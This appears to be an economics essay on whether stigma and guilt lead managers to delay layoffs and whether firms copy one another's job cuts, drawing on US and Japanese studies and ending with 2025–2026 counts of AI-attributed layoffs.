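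### What managers say about layoffs

*A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants* (Bewley, 1995) is a classic account of how managers think about layoffs. It reports 334 interviews with 372 people, most of them in Connecticut, about why employers were laying people off instead of cutting pay during the recession of the early 1990s. Of these, 258 interviews were with people in companies, usually the owners or presidents of small ones and human resources executives at large ones. The rest were with union leaders, recruiters, consultants, lawyers and people who advised the unemployed. Bewley promised confidentiality, used no tape recorder and let interviewees lead the conversation. Many were found through personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common a view was, but it covers many kinds of company, and Bewley thought the clearest patterns were probably typical.

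The employers believed that pay cuts and layoffs both hurt morale, but that the harm from layoffs was temporary because the people hurt most were gone and the others soon recovered if they believed no more layoffs were coming. Workers who resented a pay cut were still at work. Bewley drew on these interviews for his 1999 book, *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession*. In his 2013 summary of the book for Econlib, Bryan Caplan puts the damage from layoffs at a few weeks or months, provided the firm makes one big, quick cut and then reassures the remaining staff. The manager in Weingarden's paper who preferred to take the hit all at once was one of Bewley's interviewees. Another interviewee recommended paying the remaining staff more and telling them that the layoffs were over.

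This is a reason to make one large cut instead of several small ones, but not to put off the large one for long. If morale recovers within months, a firm gains little by delaying a cut that would save wages for years. AI might change that, because a firm that has just replaced 10% of its staff with AI can't easily promise that next year's models won't replace another 10%, whereas a firm that has cut jobs in a recession can plausibly promise that it has finished. Firms might therefore wait until AI can do enough of the work for a single cut to be sufficient.

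Bewley also asked employers about replacing staff with cheaper recruits, which is closer to replacing them with AI. So many people were out of work that employers could have replaced some of their staff this way, but most of those who hadn't said it would damage morale. The main reason for not replacing an entire workforce was the cost of finding and training a new one. But companies did replace their workers when they moved to places with lower wages, and Bewley concluded that the savings from replacing them locally had been too small to make up for the lost skills. If AI saves much more than a cheaper recruit would have, employers may show less restraint.

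*Layoffs in Large U.S. Firms from the Perspective of Senior Managers* (Hallock, 2006) draws on 40 interviews from 2001 and 2002, and on more than 4,600 layoff announcements covering every company that was in the Fortune 500 at any time between 1970 and 2000. *CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs* (Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier, 2023) quotes some of the managers interviewed. One chief executive called layoffs "a human decision. It is hard." Another manager avoided layoffs in December for emotional reasons, because of Christmas. A third aimed "to never terminate a good employee", which suggests that managers feel most to blame when they dismiss people who have done nothing wrong. Most people who lose their jobs to AI would have done nothing wrong.

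In public, companies tend to explain layoffs by pointing to their circumstances. Weingarden found that companies attributed 30% of mass layoffs between 2007 and 2012 to weak demand, 26% to reorganization and 21% to bankruptcy or closure. They described only 10% simply as cost reduction. But such explanations depend on the audience. Fortune (2026) described a gathering of executives where one participant preferred to talk about AI rather than falling demand, because it made the company look forward-thinking.

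### What happens when a chief executive leaves

Managers may describe themselves as more humane than they are, so their behavior is better evidence. Guenzel and colleagues collected more than 12,000 layoff announcements made between 2002 and early 2020 from a sample of 2,779 large US firms. They left out early retirement and other voluntary departures. They counted a year as a layoff year for a firm if it dismissed at least 1% of its staff or made three separate layoffs. Layoff years made up 13% of all firm-years.

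Guenzel and colleagues studied 111 chief executives who left because of death or illness. Boards often fire chief executives because business is bad, but they don't choose the timing of these departures, which helps separate the chief executive's feelings from the state of the business. The researchers compared these firms with others in the same industry, from up to five years before the departure to five years after. Beforehand, the two groups were about equally likely to make layoffs. Afterward, the annual probability of layoffs rose by 5 to 10 percentage points more at the firms with a new chief executive. Investors seem to have thought these layoffs overdue, since the firms' shares beat the market by an average of 2.6% around the announcement, while layoffs at the comparison firms had a slightly negative effect on share prices.

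A new chief executive has fewer friends among the staff, but may also have different plans or find it easier to blame the previous one. Guenzel and colleagues found no layoff announcement that mentioned a change of strategy to suit the new chief executive's skills, though companies don't have to disclose such things. Whatever the reason, the old chief executives had not made some layoffs that their successors thought worthwhile. If the increase lasted three years, it would add 15 to 30 layoff years for every 100 firms, which is a substantial backlog, though most firms didn't have one.

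Chief executives were also less likely to make layoffs the longer they had been in the job. Those at the 75th percentile of time in the job were 1.5 percentage points less likely to make layoffs in a given year than those at the 25th, a difference equal to 11% of the average probability. If a firm's steady annual probability fell from 13% to 11.5%, the average time between layoff years would rise from about 7.7 years to 8.7, so the typical delay is about a year. The result held after adjustments for profits, firm size, industry slumps and each firm's usual habits. It also held after an adjustment for the share of the board appointed under the chief executive, so it probably doesn't just reflect powerful executives avoiding unpleasant work.

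Long-serving chief executives particularly avoided layoffs in their headquarters city, where the same increase in tenure lowered the probability of a layoff by 21% of its average. This could matter for AI, which is good at many kinds of office work that companies do at headquarters. If attachment to staff delays these cuts, outside contractors and distant call centers should lose work first.

The effect of tenure was about twice as large during industry slumps, when people who lose their jobs have more trouble finding new ones. This counts against the recession argument that managers find layoffs easier to justify in bad times. Layoffs did become more common in the slumps, but long-serving chief executives resisted them more than usual. When unemployment is low, like the 4% of November 2026, managers may feel less guilty about layoffs and so postpone fewer of them.

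Guenzel and colleagues also tracked how long 1,131 chief executives from an earlier period lived. Those who had made layoffs during an industry slump later died at the rate of people almost two years older, but layoffs in normal times had no such effect. Bad slumps might themselves shorten lives, although adjusting for the fall in the firm's share price barely changed the estimate. If the layoffs were the cause, some executives suffer personally from making them and aren't only worried about publicity.

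### How easily the reluctance gives way

In *License to Layoff*, Keum and Meier (2023) tested whether conscience restrains managers from laying people off by looking at US states that made unemployment benefits more generous between 1977 and 2007. Firms less profitable than the norm for their industry usually shrank their workforce by 3.9%. When benefits rose by 10%, they shrank it by 4.9%, about a quarter more. Employers that lay off more people pay higher unemployment insurance taxes, so better benefits should, if anything, have discouraged layoffs. Managers apparently felt freer to lay off people who would have more to live on.

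The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size. Keum and Meier measured changes in total employment rather than layoffs, although a household survey that identifies layoffs gave similar results. They also used the benefits in each firm's headquarters state, but Guenzel and colleagues point out that workers' benefits depend on the state where they work.

The effect was strongest for chief executives who had risen through the firm, worked in small towns, ran family firms or were not Republicans. It was weaker when shareholders or lenders pressed for results, and Keum and Meier conclude that the moral cost of layoffs is "readily suppressed by external pressures". Competition can also remove reluctant managers. According to the abstract of a paper by Daniel Keum and Nandil Bhatia, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Nice Guys Finish Last* (2023), companies facing more competition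 from imports were more likely to dismiss chief executives who cared about others and to choose less caring successors. Caring chief executives who kept their jobs received larger bonuses, which gave them more reason to cut staff. Competition from cheap AI-based rivals could have the same effects.

Managers are reluctant to cut jobs partly because of the people around them. *Heavy Is the Crown* (2024), a study of French chief executives, finds that they find it harder to fire people close to their own workplace, especially where social life is less anonymous. The effect is weaker for executives who live farther away and so have less contact with local discontent.

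Layoffs at other firms do little to relieve managers' guilt about cutting jobs. So the more their reluctance comes from guilt, the less it would fade as layoffs spread, and the less likely a sudden jump in layoffs becomes.

A sudden jump in layoffs is also less likely if stigma deters some managers much more than others. These studies suggest that it does, depending on a manager's personality, hometown, length of service and the pressure they are under. Chief executives also leave in different years, so if layoffs had to wait for a new one, they would be spread over a long period.

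### What a layoff costs in sales

Part of the damage from stigma is lost sales. In *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, Landsman and Stremersch studied 205 layoff announcements by 20 major car brands in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. In two-thirds of cases, the brand sold less in that country in the year after the announcement than in the year before. After adjusting for other influences, they estimate that sales were 8.7% lower than they would have been without the announcement. Customers also responded less to the brand's advertising and more to its prices. Firms added to the loss by spending an average of 16% less on advertising than the study's model predicted.

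A loss of this size could outweigh the wages saved, at least at first. Suppose a brand sells $10 billion worth of cars a year in one country and keeps 20 cents of each dollar after paying for materials and other costs that vary with sales. Losing 8.7% of its sales would reduce its profit by $174 million. The layoffs in the study averaged about 1,500 people. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, dismissing them saves $150 million.

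Cars may be an extreme case, however. Car buyers will need parts and repairs for years, so a layoff can make them worry about the carmaker's future. Customers have less reason to worry when a profitable company replaces staff with AI, and a business that buys payroll software may never hear about layoffs at the vendor. The statistical adjustment may also have missed some of the bad news that caused both the layoffs and the fall in sales.

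Another problem for the stigma argument is that a layoff saves wages every year, whereas much of the damage may be temporary. If the firm in the earlier example saves $10 million a year by dismissing 100 people and loses $15 million only once, the layoff pays for itself in 18 months. Waiting another year costs the firm $10 million, so it makes sense only if the stigma cost will fall by more than that, or if most of the 100 people are about to leave anyway. A chief executive might still wait, since the guilt and bad publicity come immediately and a successor may get the credit for the savings. The loss of sales could also last longer than a year, since Landsman and Stremersch looked only at the first.

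Managers now have less reason to delay layoffs for fear of how investors will react. Weingarden cites a study by Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock in which share prices generally fell after layoff announcements, but by less in more recent years. The average fall in Guenzel and colleagues' data was only 0.3%, and Block's shares jumped when it cut nearly half its staff. Managers interviewed in 1992 or 2001 probably expected investors to react worse than they would to AI layoffs today.

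### What managers say about AI and jobs

No study appears to have asked executives directly whether they are holding back AI layoffs for fear of blame or waiting for competitors to go first. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In November 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos, about two minutes long, on AI's potential to raise productivity, its potential to displace workers, or plain facts about AI companies.

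The video about productivity made no difference on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. The video about displacement made them much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work. About two-thirds of those who saw it were less willing than the average manager in the control group. It also made them somewhat less inclined to maintain or increase their staff, and 58% were less inclined to do so than the average manager in the control group.

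Merritt and colleagues asked about ethics and employees' welfare, but their main measures don't include fear of bad publicity or attention to competitors. The reluctance in the experiment wouldn't lead to a backlog of cuts, because firms whose managers hold back from using AI still need people to do the work, and teams whose managers hire less shrink without layoffs. News of AI layoffs elsewhere might have the same effect as the video and slow adoption, which is the opposite of what the imitation argument predicts. However, participants stated these intentions minutes after watching a video, and most of them don't decide on mass layoffs.

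Senior executives seem less hesitant. In a survey by the consulting firm KPMG in the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives worldwide planned to reduce staff in some areas within two to five years because of AI, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). KPMG's Walsh attributes the slow returns on AI to the difficulty of changing established processes, a reason for delay unrelated to stigma. *'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at billion-dollar companies that already used AI agents or other automation, and 80% had cut headcount. The companies that cut most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut least. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs even though AI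 has not yet made them more productive, so their managers are not waiting until AI can do the work.

In regular interviews with central banks, companies mostly report cutting jobs through attrition. In the Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025) for December, more British firms reported that they weren't replacing people who left. In February 2026, firms were reducing headcount mainly this way while using more automation and AI. By March, they expected further cuts to be modest and to come mostly from attrition and voluntary redundancy, in which people agree to leave, usually for a payment. They cited weak demand and higher labor costs as well as automation.

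In *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), the Reserve Bank of Australia reports that the more than 100 medium-sized and large firms it surveyed expected AI to save labor in the long run. The firms thought headcount might rise at first and then decline slightly, according to Capital Brief.

Firms with falling revenue are more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring. In *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), a survey of managers, 41.9% of firms with a sustained fall in revenue expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff, compared with 28.5% of other firms. For experienced staff, the figures were 41% and 22.6%. This fits the view that recessions trigger job cuts that AI has made possible, although firms with falling revenue would probably expect to hire less even without AI.

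What managers say about their plans can go out of date quickly. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was skeptical of AI layoffs in 2025 and cut 4,000 customer support jobs six weeks later, according to The New Republic. He may have changed his mind, or never been as skeptical as his public remarks suggested. A better survey would ask managers how many people their firm would employ if it were starting again with today's AI, how many it employs now, and why the numbers differ. It could then ask half the managers to suppose that their closest competitor had just cut a fifth of its staff, to test whether their plans change.

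### A delay or a different way of cutting

Much of the reluctance in these studies affects how firms cut jobs more than when. Long-serving chief executives are less likely to make layoffs in December, even in years when they do make them, but waiting until the new year delays a layoff by only a few weeks. *How Managers Experience Downsizing* (Koivunen, Viitala and Ekman, 2024), based on 21 interviews at a large Finnish manufacturer, reports that managers who had to carry out layoffs moved between professional, loyal, empathic and critical attitudes to the task. Such feelings may affect how kindly a company treats people, but companies often leave the task to middle managers who had no say in the decision. Chief executives used to boast about how many workers AI could replace. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that they have become more careful about linking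 AI to job cuts, but a company can change its wording without keeping anyone on.

Some companies now do the opposite of what Bewley's interviewees advised. Researchers at the job-review site Glassdoor describe "forever layoffs", or repeated small cuts, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of Amazon, which followed cuts in October with more in January. Glassdoor's researchers also found that layoffs hurt morale as much at profitable companies as at struggling ones. Companies that make repeated cuts despite the damage to morale are less likely to be delaying cuts to make them all at once. Repeated cuts could also be a sensible response to AI that keeps improving, since no single cut would be the last. Jeon and Shapiro (2006) show in a theoretical model that firms may cut all at once or in stages, depending on what it costs to keep the remaining workers committed.

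The clearest evidence of delay suggests that it lasts about a year. In Guenzel and colleagues' data, attachment to staff lengthens the gap between layoffs by about that much. Weingarden found in an earlier paper that when a firm's revenue or profits fall, layoffs become more likely immediately and stay more likely for a year or more. Some of that lag probably comes from planning, or from hope that customers will return, and that hope would not be a reason to keep people whose work AI has taken over.

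Even a year's delay could be enough for a wave if AI reduced the need for labor quickly. Layoffs normally run at about 1% of employment a month, so to raise them by half for two quarters, firms would have to dismiss an extra 3% of their staff. The earlier example of a firm of 1,000 people, which loses 12% of them a year and replaces nobody, would have a surplus of 3% after one year if its need for labor had fallen by about 15%. If most firms in an industry were in that position and dismissed their surplus workers within the same six months, this would meet the test for a wave. But so far AI seems to have reduced the need for labor much more slowly than that, even in software engineering.

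## Do firms copy one another's layoffs?

Firms that lay people off at about the same time may be copying one another, but they may also have separate reasons. The economist Charles Manski described this problem in 1993, and *Leverage Dynamics in Product-Market Networks* (2026) recounts it in discussing company debt. Firms may make similar decisions because they affect one another, because connected firms tend to be alike already, or because they face common shocks.

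Two firms can appear to copy each other's layoffs even when they ignore each other. Suppose half of all years are bad for their industry, and each firm has a 30% chance of making layoffs in a bad year and a 5% chance in a good one. The second firm then makes layoffs in 26% of the years when the first does, and in 16% of the years when the first doesn't. The rates differ because a year when the first firm makes layoffs is probably a bad one, which makes layoffs at the second more likely too.

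Researchers can test for influence by finding an event that changes one firm's decision but has no direct effect on its rivals. *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* (2014) used share-price movements specific to one company to test whether its rivals' borrowing changed in response. The chief executive deaths that Guenzel and colleagues studied could provide a similar test for layoffs. If a new chief executive made more layoffs and rival firms then did the same, the first firm's layoffs would be the likely cause. This wouldn't prove copying, because the rivals might be cutting costs to compete with a firm whose own costs had fallen.

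Research on layoffs has mostly relied on less direct evidence, such as the order in which firms cut jobs and whether those with the most to lose from criticism cut last.

### How Japanese firms began to cut jobs

Japan in the 1990s is the closest historical case of a stigma against job cuts giving way. Large Japanese companies hired men straight from school or university and had an unwritten agreement to keep them until they retired, traditionally at 55. After the financial bubble burst in 1991, sales fell and many managers decided they had too many people. Estimates of the surplus reached 6 million workers nationwide.

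*Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001) combined interviews with records of 1,638 listed firms. A government official told the researchers that people saw a firm that cut staff as a "bad company". Managers worried that they would lose customers and recruits, and that investors and trading partners would take job cuts as a sign of desperation. Some of this fear came from the oil crises of the 1970s. The Bank of Japan reported that companies that cut staff then had damaged their image and their relations with unions, and that many thought the harm had been greater than expected.

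In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. The press treated this as a sign that permanent employment was coming to an end. Several weeks later Pioneer backed down, reportedly because of the bad publicity and pressure from its union. It had drawn heavy criticism for a very small saving, which gave other firms a reason to wait until someone else had made cuts. Within a few years, similar announcements by other firms drew no comment.

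Ahmadjian and Robinson counted a firm as cutting staff if its workforce shrank by at least 5% in a year. They also looked at cuts of at least 10%.

| Share of firms whose workforce shrank by | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| At least 10% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% |

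By 1997 more than half of the firms had made a cut of at least 5% at some point in the decade. The share of firms making such cuts rose gradually, by 5.7 percentage points in 1993, then by 5.3, 4.6 and 3.5. If each cut had made the next one much easier, the increases should have grown, at least at first. Annual figures can hide a burst within a year, but these are very different from the imitation example, in which more than half of all firms cut jobs within two quarters.

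At first, firms were less likely to cut staff if they were large or old, paid high wages for their industry, or had often appeared in an annual ranking of the employers that graduates most admired. These differences faded as more firms made cuts, which is evidence that firms copied one another. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers" because the public is less likely to single out any one firm when many are cutting, and a firm can tell its employees that everyone else is doing it.

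Their estimates also give a rough idea of how common staff cuts had to become before these restraints disappeared. For a firm with an average record of losses, size, high wages and a good reputation no longer made cuts less likely once an average of about 15% of firms a year had cut staff over the previous three years. For age, the figure was about 19%. The three-year average passed 15% in time to affect decisions in 1996. These estimates are averages for whole groups of firms and have wide margins of error, but they are a rare attempt to measure anything like the thresholds in Granovetter's model.

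Ahmadjian and Robinson tested several other explanations. One was that large firms waited only because they could afford to lose money for longer. These firms tolerated more years of poor results before cutting, but cuts elsewhere still made a difference after adjusting for this. A worsening economy doesn't explain the pattern either, because cuts kept spreading until 1996, although business confidence was lowest in 1994 and growth picked up after that year. Throughout the period, the firms that cut jobs were mainly those with poor profits and sales, so cutting did not become a fashion among healthy firms.

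A gradual change in attitudes is harder to rule out. The measure of cuts at other firms is nearly the same for every firm in a given year, so the study has only eight years to compare. Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for a general upward trend, which was substantial, but assumed it was the same for large and small firms. In 1994 a leading association of Japanese executives called for more flexible employment. If that reassured large, respected companies more than small ones, the result would look just like safety in numbers, even if no firm had paid attention to the others.

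The results are also weaker for big cuts. When Ahmadjian and Robinson repeated the analysis for cuts of at least 10%, the effect of reputation still weakened significantly as cuts spread, but the effects of size, age and wages did not. They suggest that cuts this large were still rare enough to attract attention. That may be right, but the share of firms making them stopped growing after 1995, so Japanese firms seem to have lost their inhibitions about modest cuts but not drastic ones.

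Once a firm had cut staff, it was more likely to do so again, perhaps because firms find the first cut hardest to make, or because some had problems that one cut didn't solve. If the first explanation is right, a firm that has already made layoffs for other reasons will be quicker to replace people with AI.

### How many Japanese workers lost their jobs

The Japanese firms shrank by hiring fewer people, encouraging early retirement, transferring staff to affiliated companies and dismissing people. Ahmadjian and Robinson count all of these as breaches of the permanent employment system, which depended on a steady intake of graduates. They acknowledge that direct layoffs were a small proportion of the total. At firms with more than 1,000 employees, the share of departures caused by the company's circumstances, rather than by retirement or personal reasons, rose from 2.3% in 1980 to 9.3% in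 1998.

Kambayashi and Kato (2017), in *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years*, used large government surveys to estimate the share of workers who still had the same employer ten years later. For Japanese men aged 30 to 44 with university degrees and at least five years at their employer, the figure stayed at around 80% from the 1980s to 2007, despite the stagnation of the 1990s. Among comparable Americans aged 30 to 34, it fell from nearly 60% in the 1980s to about 40% in the 1990s, although the US economy was booming for much of that time.

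These findings are compatible with the spread of cuts among listed firms. If 80% of workers stay for ten years, only about 2.2% leave each year. A firm with equal numbers of employees at every age from 22 to 59 would lose another 2.6% a year to retirement. If it hired nobody, it would shrink by nearly 5% a year without dismissing anyone, and a few early retirements would make it count as cutting staff.

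This stability made jobs less secure for other workers, namely the young and recent hires, including those hired in mid-career. In 1997, 67.8% of male graduates aged 30 to 34 had been with their employer for at least five years, but by 2002 only 59.5% had. Among less educated men aged 25 to 29, the share fell from more than half in 1982 to 40% in 2007. Some of the damage was temporary. By 2007, 63.4% of the male graduates who had been 30 to 34 in 2002 had at least five years with their employer, close to the figure for most earlier generations at the same age.

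Kambayashi and Kato may have missed some of the job losses that matter most here. They left out people who were over 44 at the start of each ten-year period, because mandatory retirement would have distorted the figures. But senior staff like those at Pioneer were a natural target for early retirement. The surveys also cover employees of all kinds of private firms, so a change limited to large listed companies would be harder to see.

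Still, the stigma against dismissing established employees seems to have largely survived. Japanese firms became more willing to shrink their workforces once other firms had, mostly at the expense of people who hadn't yet settled into a job. This is less like a sudden wave of layoffs than like the gradual view of AI job losses, in which employers protect existing staff and stop hiring beginners.

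### Layoff announcements in the United States

Ahmadjian and Robinson cite research by Art Budros, who found that larger US firms were more likely to cut staff. Budros reasoned that large firms are more visible and that their shareholders would criticize them for not making cuts. In Japan, visibility made large firms hold back, because the public and the press would criticize them for layoffs. So a large firm might be among the first or the last to make layoffs, depending on whether it cares more about the opinion of its shareholders or that of the public and the press.

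In *Strategic Corporate Layoffs*, a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund, Agarwal and Kolev (2016) found that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US firms, often announce layoffs within days of one another, even though the average company in the index announces them only once every five years. Layoff announcements by private firms of similar size don't cluster in this way.

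Some of this closeness is bound to be chance. If each of 500 companies announces layoffs once every five years, there are 100 announcements a year, or about two a week. If the companies chose their dates at random, another announcement would follow within five working days about 86% of the time. SMU Cox's *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters*, a summary from the business school where Kolev was a professor, reports more clustering than chance would produce. Using data from 1970 to 2010, the researchers found this excess over periods from a single day to more than two weeks.

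They also found that other large companies tended to announce layoffs after one of the 20 largest had done so. This pattern was twice as strong when the two firms were in the same industry. The followers tended to have new chief executives whose pay depended heavily on the share price. Firms covered by many stock analysts did not follow, perhaps because investors already knew them too well for the timing of an announcement to matter much.

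Agarwal and Kolev attribute the clusters of layoffs to executives' concern for their reputation among investors. A layoff may mean that a company has a poor chief executive, or that times are hard for everyone. Investors are more likely to blame the chief executive in good times, so chief executives have a reason to delay layoffs until times are hard.

In an invented example, investors initially think a chief executive is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good year, good chief executives need to make layoffs 5% of the time and bad ones 20%, so a layoff reduces the probability that the chief executive is good from 50% to 20% (5 ÷ 25). In a bad year, when the figures are 30% and 45%, a layoff reduces it only to 40% (30 ÷ 75). A chief executive who needs to make layoffs in a good year will therefore look better by delaying them until a bad year. Even if they all did this, adding the good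 year's layoffs to the bad year's, the probability would fall only to 35% (35 ÷ 100).

Investors don't always know how well the economy is doing. When one of the country's largest companies announces layoffs, they become more pessimistic about the economy, so other chief executives can announce their own layoffs over the next few days and take less of the blame. These executives have already decided that they need layoffs and are waiting for a large company to go first, unlike the managers in the reputational herding described earlier, who copy a decision to seem capable.

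The comparison with private firms is the best evidence for this explanation. A private retailer has much the same customers and costs as a listed one, so if bad economic news alone caused the clusters, private firms should have them too. But listed companies also publish their financial results in the same few weeks of each quarter and often announce layoffs alongside them, which could produce clusters without any concern for reputation. This shared timing explains less well why the companies with fewer analysts were the ones that followed. Guenzel and colleagues found that new chief executives make more layoffs in general, so they may just be more likely to have one ready to announce.

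The fall in a company's share price also seems too small to explain long delays. Guenzel and colleagues found an average fall of 0.3%, which is a poor reason to postpone a money-saving layoff for a year, though it might justify a week's delay. Chief executives may care more about their own standing than about the share price. But if investors welcome AI layoffs, as they did at Block, companies have nothing to gain by waiting for bad news before announcing them.

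*Essays on Financial Economics and Macroeconomics* (Agarwal, 2012), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, has some evidence of longer delays. Listed firms were twice as likely as private ones to make mass layoffs in a recession month. The firms whose announcements clustered within days were also more likely to make mass layoffs during recessions. This suggests that the same firms time their layoffs to be less conspicuous, both within days of other firms' announcements and during recessions, although they may also be the ones whose sales suffer most in a recession.

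### When rivals share the same news

A company's layoffs can reveal something about its whole industry. If a carmaker cuts jobs because people are buying fewer cars, other carmakers probably have the same problem and may soon cut jobs too. *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices* (Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro, 2018), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, looks for signs of this in share prices. It covers 676 layoff announcements that large US companies made between 1979 and 2010, and measures how the shares of other companies in the same industry moved over the three days around each one.

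When a company announced layoffs and its shares rose relative to the market, its rivals' shares rose by an average of 0.44%. When its shares fell, its rivals' shares fell by 0.60%. Bordeman and colleagues give slightly larger figures, 0.51% and 0.65%, in the published version. If investors had thought the layoffs only made one company stronger or weaker, its rivals' shares should have moved the other way. The effect was strongest in technology industries and for companies whose value depended on future growth. Bordeman and colleagues conclude that investors treat a layoff as news about the industry's prospects.

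However, share prices might move together for other reasons. Bordeman and colleagues sorted the announcements by whether the announcing company's shares rose or fell. Any other industry news in those three days would have pushed the company and its rivals in the same direction, even if investors had learned nothing from the layoff. Imitation could also produce this result, because if investors like a company's layoffs and expect its rivals to copy them, the rivals' shares should rise too.

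*Competitive and Contagion Effects in Corporate Layoff Announcements* finds, by contrast, that when a company announced layoffs, its rivals' shares rose slightly on average, which suggests that investors expected the rivals to benefit from the company's troubles. Some rivals suffered when the announcement contained bad news about the industry. But when the company dominated its industry, the results pointed to a gain for its competitors. If other companies still made layoffs after a dominant one did, shared bad news would be a less convincing explanation.

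Bordeman and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the clusters themselves. They began with 2,364 announcements and dropped, among others, those within five days of the company's earnings report or within 100 days of its previous layoff. Fewer than a third remained, and a preliminary check found no clear clusters in time among them. Many of the clusters that Agarwal and Kolev found may come from the calendar of earnings reports, but any clusters would also be harder to detect in the smaller sample.

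Layoffs can also spread through lost business. Bordeman and colleagues cite a study by Christina Gathmann and two colleagues of 62 mass layoffs in Germany. Four years after a mass layoff, employment had fallen by 5% at local firms in the same broad industry and by 2.4% at other local firms. These firms may have lost customers, suppliers or skilled workers in the area, so they could have cut jobs without copying the layoff. The losses built up over years, much too slowly to explain announcements a few days apart.

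A company's own finances are a better guide to when it will make layoffs than the state of its industry. *The Timing of Mass Layoff Episodes* (Weingarden, 2017) found that the lasting effect of a fall in revenue, mentioned earlier, hardly changed after accounting for share-price returns in the industry and the overall market. But a fall in revenue of about 10% in a quarter raised the probability of layoffs in that quarter by only about half a percentage point, from an average of under 3%.

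This counts against the idea that companies make layoffs mainly because of shared industry news. It isn't evidence for or against copying, because Weingarden's analysis did not include rivals' layoffs. A company could well spend a year or more building up reasons to cut jobs and then wait for a competitor to go first. To test for copying, researchers would need to compare companies that had the same recent revenue history but differed in whether their rivals had just made layoffs.

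### Whether copying adds layoffs or only moves them

Copying might change only the timing of layoffs, or it might cause layoffs that would never have happened otherwise. If it changes only the timing, a lull should follow each cluster of layoffs, and the total over several years should stay the same. If it causes extra layoffs, there should be no lull, and many of the firms that copy should have healthy sales. With AI, the extra layoffs would include those at firms where the technology can't yet do the work, and some of these firms would soon have to hire again.

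The American evidence is mostly about when firms announce layoffs. Planning a mass layoff at a large company usually takes more than a few days, so a firm that announces one a week after its rival had probably already decided on it. Kolev told SMU Cox, "We are not saying there are too many layoffs," but said they might come much more smoothly if executives weren't worried about their reputation with investors.

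Moving layoffs by a few days can't cause a wave. If every firm brought its layoffs forward by two weeks at the same moment, average layoffs over two quarters would rise by less than 8%. Every firm would have to bring forward about three months of layoffs to raise that average by 50% through timing alone. Three months is much longer than the clusters Agarwal and Kolev observed, but much shorter than the delays in their model, in which executives may put off layoffs throughout a period of growth.

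If those longer delays are real, imitation adds to the layoffs in a recession, because executives learn from the first large layoffs that investors will accept theirs. Agarwal and Kolev argue that concern for reputation makes layoffs rise and fall more sharply with the economy, but this claim depends more on their model than the finding of daily clusters does.

Japan offers better evidence of long delays. Large and respected firms seem to have held back for several years, and the cuts had not let up by 1997, when more than a fifth of firms were still reducing staff by at least 5%. But the firms that cut were still mainly the ones in trouble. As layoffs became more common, struggling firms seem to have felt freer to make cuts they already had reason to make. Some might never have made them if the stigma had remained as strong as it was in 1990, so a few of the cuts may have been additional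 and not just late.

There is some evidence that American firms have made unnecessary cuts. Ahmadjian and Robinson cite Budros's finding that US firms increasingly cut staff to please shareholders and keep up with business fashion, whether or not they needed to. By the mid-1990s, the business press was criticizing companies for "corporate anorexia". Pfeffer's account of technology companies in 2022 is similar. But neither account shows how many of the jobs would have survived if other firms had not cut staff.

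The evidence that copying changes when firms make layoffs is stronger than the evidence that it increases the number of jobs lost. But cutting jobs sooner can lead to layoffs where attrition would have been enough. Take a firm of 1,000 people where 12% leave each year and AI has made 30 jobs unnecessary. If the firm stops hiring for three months, about 30 people will leave and it won't have to dismiss anyone. If a rival's announcement prompts it to cut the jobs at once, it will lay off 30 people and end up with the same number of jobs.

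## What the job cuts of 2025 and 2026 show

US employers blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but the monthly numbers swung widely. A cut is AI-attributed if the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 such cuts in all of 2025. *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the firm's 2026 count had passed 87,000 by the end of May. Human Resources Director (2026), in *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, puts it at 142,393 by the end of November. The table breaks down Challenger's running totals by period.

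| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Average per month | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5,000 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–April 2026 | about 49,000 | 12,000 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | about 25,000 | 13,000 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,900 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

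November's AI-attributed job cuts were more than 16 times October's 1,265. Most of the increase probably came from P&G, which plans to cut up to 15,600 jobs over the four years to 2030. If Challenger attributed all 15,600 to AI, they made up about three-quarters of November's AI-attributed cuts. Spread evenly over the four years, they would come to about 325 a month.

Blumenfeld reports that insurers also announced 5,711 cuts in November, just above their previous record of 5,459 in November 2008. Allstate, which is based in Illinois, named AI as a factor in its cuts. Announced cuts in Illinois rose to 7,160, from 2,058 in November 2025, so Allstate may account for most of the insurance record. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, stressed that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, not only technology companies. This spread beyond technology is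 new, but so far it comes largely from two employers.

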